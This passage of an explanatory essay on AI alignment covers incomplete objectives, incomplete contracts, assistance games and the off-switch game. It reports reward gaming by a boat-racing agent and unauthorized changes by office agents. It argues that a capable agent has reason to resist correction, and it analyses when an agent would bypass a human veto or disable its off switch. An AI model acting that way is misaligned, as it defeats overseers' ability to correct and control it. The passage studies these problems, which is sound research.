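| 1 | A and D | B and C | (6.78, 2, 2, 6.78) | 17.56 |
| 2 | B and A | C and D | (5, 5, 2, 6.78) | 18.78 |
| 3 | C and D | A and B | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

In each round, the agent evens out the two attributes it may change. Freezing the other attributes without updating the objective would have ended at a utility of 17.56. From most starting states, the process approaches the optimum without reaching it exactly, but true utility does not fall along the way. A principal who returns late therefore loses only time, whereas the slow principal in the updating example lost the whole gain.

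In the proof, true utility must converge because it never falls and cannot exceed its maximum. In the limit, all sensitivities must be equal and the agent must be using the whole resource, since otherwise another round would raise utility further.

It remains to show that such a state, s*, is the best one. Let α be the shared sensitivity and s′ any other feasible state. Because C is convex, its slopes at s* never overstate the cost of moving to s′, so

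Σ (s′ᵢ − s*ᵢ) ∂C/∂sᵢ ≤ C(s′) − C(s*) ≤ 0.

Because U is concave, its slopes never understate the benefit. Each slope of U is α times the matching slope of C, which gives

U(s′) − U(s*) ≤ α Σ (s′ᵢ − s*ᵢ) ∂C/∂sᵢ ≤ 0.

Under these curvature assumptions, if no small trade raises utility, no large trade will either. Without them, a large trade could help even when the sensitivities are equal. For example, if true utility were A² + B² and A + B could not exceed 10, the sensitivities would be equal at A = B = 5, where utility is 50, but A = 10 and B = 0 would give 100.

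The procedure requires a proxy that can include at least two attributes. With only one, the agent can't increase it once the resource is fully in use, because the proxy has no other attribute to reduce. Updating the proxy without holding the omitted attributes fixed can work with a single attribute, because the agent can increase it by reducing the omitted ones.

The proof also doesn't account for attributes that have reached their floors. Suppose well-being (D) cannot fall below 8 and the system is at (1, 1, 5.83, 8). D is the least sensitive attribute but is already at its floor, so a proxy on A and D achieves nothing in any round, and true utility stays at 15.83 although 18.39 is feasible. The principal can avoid this by choosing the least sensitive attribute that can still fall.

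Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that combining the two remedies requires the assumptions of both, and that each set is hard to meet in practice. This slightly overstates the requirements. The proof doesn't use the assumption that the agent is efficient, because an agent that cannot change the omitted attributes cannot waste them. But the principal still has to rank the attributes by sensitivity, and the agent has to leave everything outside the proxy unchanged.

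Lindner and colleagues suggest a less demanding way to combine the two ideas. Designers could treat a high impact score as a sign that the agent should stop and ask them for feedback, instead of subtracting the score from the agent's reward.

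## How can an objective be corrected if nobody can state it in full?

An agent that stops to ask for feedback needs somebody who can answer, but in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model the principal can never answer completely, because no proxy is allowed to cover all L attributes. People who hire others have the same difficulty, which economists and legal scholars have studied for decades.

### Incomplete contracts

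If an employer could write down what a worker would receive for every action in every circumstance, the worker's interests would match the employer's perfectly. Real agreements are nearly always *incomplete contracts*, which leave some circumstances out. For example, a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, argue that AI objectives have gaps for the same reasons contracts do. Sometimes designers simply make a mistake. OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game without foreseeing that it would circle around the targets and never finish the race. Some outcomes are too hard to measure, as the recommender's designers found with community well-being. Drafting also takes time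 and effort, so at some point designers stop working through contingencies. They may also leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Designers should therefore look for the best incomplete objective, much as economists look for the best incomplete contract.

### Paying teachers for test scores

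In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed workers who have several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. One of their examples is a teacher who has limited hours to divide between preparing students for tests and teaching creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure than test scores. A bonus for test scores raises the pay for test preparation but not for problem-solving, so the teacher shifts hours to test preparation. If the lost problem-solving matters enough to the school, it does better to pay a fixed salary.

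Hadfield-Menell describes the model of incomplete proxies as an extreme case of this problem, in which the principal can measure some tasks perfectly and others not at all. But the advice to weaken the measurable incentive doesn't apply directly. Halving the reward for A + B doesn't change the outcome in the recommender example, because the state that maximizes A + B also maximizes half of it. A smaller bonus works on teachers because they have other reasons to act, such as wanting their pupils to learn.

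Weakening an incentive affects an AI agent only if the objective also contains something that competes with that incentive. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a self-driving car, whose designers may need to keep the reward for speed low so that a much less reliable reward for cooperative driving still has an effect.

The updating remedy instead keeps the incentive at full strength and changes what it rewards. For this to work, the principal must be able to return in time and include hard-to-measure attributes in the proxy. Holmström and Milgrom's advice is better suited to a school that sets teachers' salaries once and never expects to have a good measure of problem-solving.

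### Implied terms and renegotiation

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also explain the limits of comparing AI objectives to human contracts. Workers have their own desires, so a contract has to give them a reason to put the employer's interests first. An AI system starts with only the goal its designers give it, so in principle its goal matches theirs. A conflict arises when the stated reward differs from what the designers meant.

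Human contracts also include terms that nobody wrote down. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and a vase is in the way. The worker walks around it, because breaking it could mean a bill, a bad reputation or a guilty conscience. A robot whose reward function contains only the written terms ignores the vase.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to the alignment problem will need something like these implied terms. They want systems that can predict what a community would condemn. They don't propose writing the community's norms into the system, which they consider as impossible as writing a complete contract. Today's language models are much better placed to make such predictions than the robots of 2018, but the office agents described earlier still made unauthorized changes.

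Renegotiation also works differently with a worker, who usually has to agree to new terms and may want payment for doing so. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell avoid this issue by assuming that the agent obeys. But their agent treats each proxy as its whole goal, and a new proxy will usually lead it away from what it is maximizing now. The agent therefore has no reason of its own to accept a correction, and a sufficiently capable one would have a reason to prevent it.

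### A shared goal that only the principal knows

An *assistance game* removes this conflict by giving the principal and the agent the same payoff, the principal's true utility, which only the principal knows. The agent therefore treats a proxy, an order or a press of the off switch as evidence about their shared goal.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a basic version. (Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a goal from behaviour.) It works as follows:

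1. Chance picks a starting state s and a parameter θ, which determines what the principal values. The principal sees θ. The agent knows only how likely each possible θ is.
2. Both players see the current state. The principal chooses an action aᴴ and the agent chooses an action aᴿ.
3. Both receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), and see what the other did.
4. The world moves to a new state, which depends on the old state and both actions, and the players choose again. They try to maximize the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards discounted.

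The shared payoff gives the principal a reason to teach the agent. In one example, the principal makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the agent makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the principal values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Acting alone, the principal would make two staples, worth 1.02. An agent that assumed the principal was maximizing immediate reward would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. By making one of each instead, the principal gives up 0.02 but leads the agent to make 50 of each, worth 50.

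In the basic game, principals know what they want, even if they can't write it down. In his dissertation, Hadfield-Menell also considers principals who are still learning what they want. An agent that assumes they already know will mistake their experiments for preferences. The principal could signal what they like by repeating choices that turned out well and switching after bad ones. But if the agent expects them to do the opposite, the principal can get the worst possible result.

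### Why an uncertain agent accepts a veto

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same idea to shutdown. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the principal to decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the agent believes the action is worth +4 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4, and the principal knows which value is correct.

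- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4, because a perfectly rational principal allows the action only if it is good.

Waiting is worth 2 more than acting at once because the veto prevents an expected harm of 2. If the principal is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. The agent accepts the veto because the principal's decision contains information about whether the action is good. If the off switch worked at random, waiting would be worth only a fraction of 0.4, and the agent would do better to disable the switch.

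Waiting is less valuable if the principal can make mistakes. If the principal makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 2.4 − 4.4e, which is better than acting at once when e is below about 45%. If the agent is 95% sure that the action is good, the limit falls to about 6%. An agent that is certain the action is good will bypass the principal if there is any chance of a mistaken veto.

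Hadfield-Menell derives a general formula for an agent whose belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

advantage of waiting = σ²r − |μ|c.

Here r is the average rate at which the principal becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises, and c is the chance that the principal overrules the agent's best guess. The agent has more reason to wait for the principal when it is uncertain about the action's value, and more reason to decide alone when it strongly expects the action to be good or bad. Deciding alone is sometimes desirable, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

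*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a very uncertain agent has a strong incentive to defer but is too inefficient to be useful. The original result also assumes that asking carries no penalty. In the example with a perfect principal, the agent would stop asking if the penalty for each question were greater than 2.

An agent can also be wrong about when the principal is making a mistake. Hadfield-Menell imagines a coffee robot that learns to correct its sleepy owner's orders. The owner has a weekly calorie budget and sometimes chooses a lighter drink. Because the robot's model leaves out the budget, it treats these choices as errors and starts making only high-calorie drinks. Here the omitted attribute is missing from the agent's model of the principal, and uncertainty about the goal cannot protect an attribute that the model cannot represent.

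### When the agent knows something the principal does not

The off-switch game assumes that the principal knows everything the agent knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2025). In one of their examples, an AI assistant writes code to delete files. Only the principal knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of 0.

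| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the principal has to decide without knowing the type of code. Running the code is worth −1 on average with version 1.0 and +2 with version 2.0, so the principal allows it only with version 2.0. The average payoff is 1.

The assistant and the principal do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The principal can then infer from a question that the code is modern, and again allows it only with version 2.0. The average payoff rises to 1.75. So even an agent that shares the goal of a perfectly rational principal may do best to act without asking.

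Full communication would solve this. If the assistant could say which type of code it had written, the principal could make every decision, and the average payoff would be 2. Garber and colleagues show that giving the principal more information, or allowing limited messages, never lowers the best achievable payoff but can make the agent defer less often. Less deference matters because designers want an off switch partly in case the agent has the wrong goal. The game excludes that possibility by giving both players the same payoff.

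### Conservative optimization

In his dissertation, Hadfield-Menell calls the two remedies *conservative optimization*, which limits unintended changes, and *dynamic incentive protocols*, which update the objective. He puts both into practice by using uncertainty about the goal, through *inverse reward design*, which treats a proxy as evidence about the true goal.

Designers usually test a proxy in some environment and keep it if the agent behaves well there. The proxy therefore reveals something about what they value in that environment, but little about anything absent from it. If w is the true goal, w̃ the proxy and Ẽ the environment where the designer developed it, the method assumes that

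P(w̃ | w, Ẽ) ∝ exp(β × expected true utility of the behaviour that w̃ produces in Ẽ),

where β measures how good the designer is at choosing proxies. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true goal.

Hadfield-Menell tested this in Lavaland, a small grid world where the agent should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt to grass. The designer develops the proxy on a map without lava, so the proxy gives no evidence about whether the true goal penalizes or rewards lava. When lava covers 5% of a new map, an agent that takes the proxy literally may walk through the lava. The conservative agent plans for the worst of a sample of possible goals, so it tends to go around.

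The conservative agent entered lava less often than the literal one, even when it had no lava detector and worked from raw sensor readings. Both agents did worse when a classifier first sorted the terrain into dirt, grass and target, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

This is less strict than keeping every omitted attribute constant, because the agent only avoids changes that could be bad under some plausible goal. But like an impact penalty, the method needs a baseline, since comparing worst cases requires a common reference point. Hadfield-Menell tried three baselines, and the best was the behaviour that the proxy had produced in the original environment. He suspects the right choice depends on the situation.

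### Stating an objective in pieces

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's protocol, each new proxy replaces the last. In the dissertation's dynamic incentive protocol, the agent keeps every proxy and estimates a single goal that would explain each one in the environment where the designer wrote it. Such an agent might have helped the slow principal in the recommender example, who kept alternating between A + B and C + D, because together those proxies suggest that all four attributes matter.

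Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, had already tested this approach with people recruited online. Participants used sliders to adjust the weights in a reward function until the agent's path matched a given path. In one condition, they set the weights separately for each environment, and the system combined the results. In the other, they looked for one set of weights that worked in every environment. The researchers had generated the given paths from a known goal, so they could measure *regret*, the true utility lost when the agent used the resulting objective in new environments.

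| Task | Participants | Separate proxies compared with one joint proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Grid world with five terrain types | 30 | Less time (p = 0.04), less regret (p < 0.01), and ease of use rated 5.49 instead of 2.35 out of 7 |
| Robot arm moving near a person, a vase and a table | 60 | Less time (p < 0.01), less regret (p < 0.0001), and higher ratings for ease of use |

Across the two tasks, separate proxies reduced time by 51.4% and regret by 69.8% on average. To check whether the inference method alone explained the improvement, the researchers also applied it to the joint proxy. In the grid world, this reduced regret, but separate proxies still did significantly better.

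The benefits were smaller in follow-up experiments, averaging 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret. They also depended on how the problem divided up:

- **Number of environments.** Separate proxies saved a significant amount of time with five environments, but not with three, seven or nine. They still led to less regret overall.
- **Features in each environment.** The approach helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. With only two, the trade-offs were trivial, and with all five, each environment was as complicated as the whole problem.
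- **Room for error.** Regret fell significantly when many different weights would produce the right path in each environment, but not when few would.

These results are good evidence that people can state an objective more easily in pieces than all at once. But the participants had a slider for every feature that mattered, and they could see the correct behaviour in advance. A platform's designers have neither advantage when the objective is community well-being. The agent's actions also didn't change the later environments, so the experiments don't show how often a principal needs to return to correct the objective.

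The method also assumes that a single, unchanging goal lies behind all the proxies. *Irreversible Actions in Assistance Games with a Dynamic Goal* (Mayer, 2024), an MIT thesis that Hadfield-Menell supervised, studies what happens when the goal changes. When the principal acted randomly or only approximately optimally, the agent took more irreversible actions as the goal changed more often. One might expect the opposite from an agent that knows the goal could change. With an optimal principal, the agent rarely took any irreversible actions. Mayer's games had only two or four nodes, so the pattern may not hold in larger ones. Still, a principal who plans frequent revisions to the objective shouldn't assume that the agent will keep them possible.
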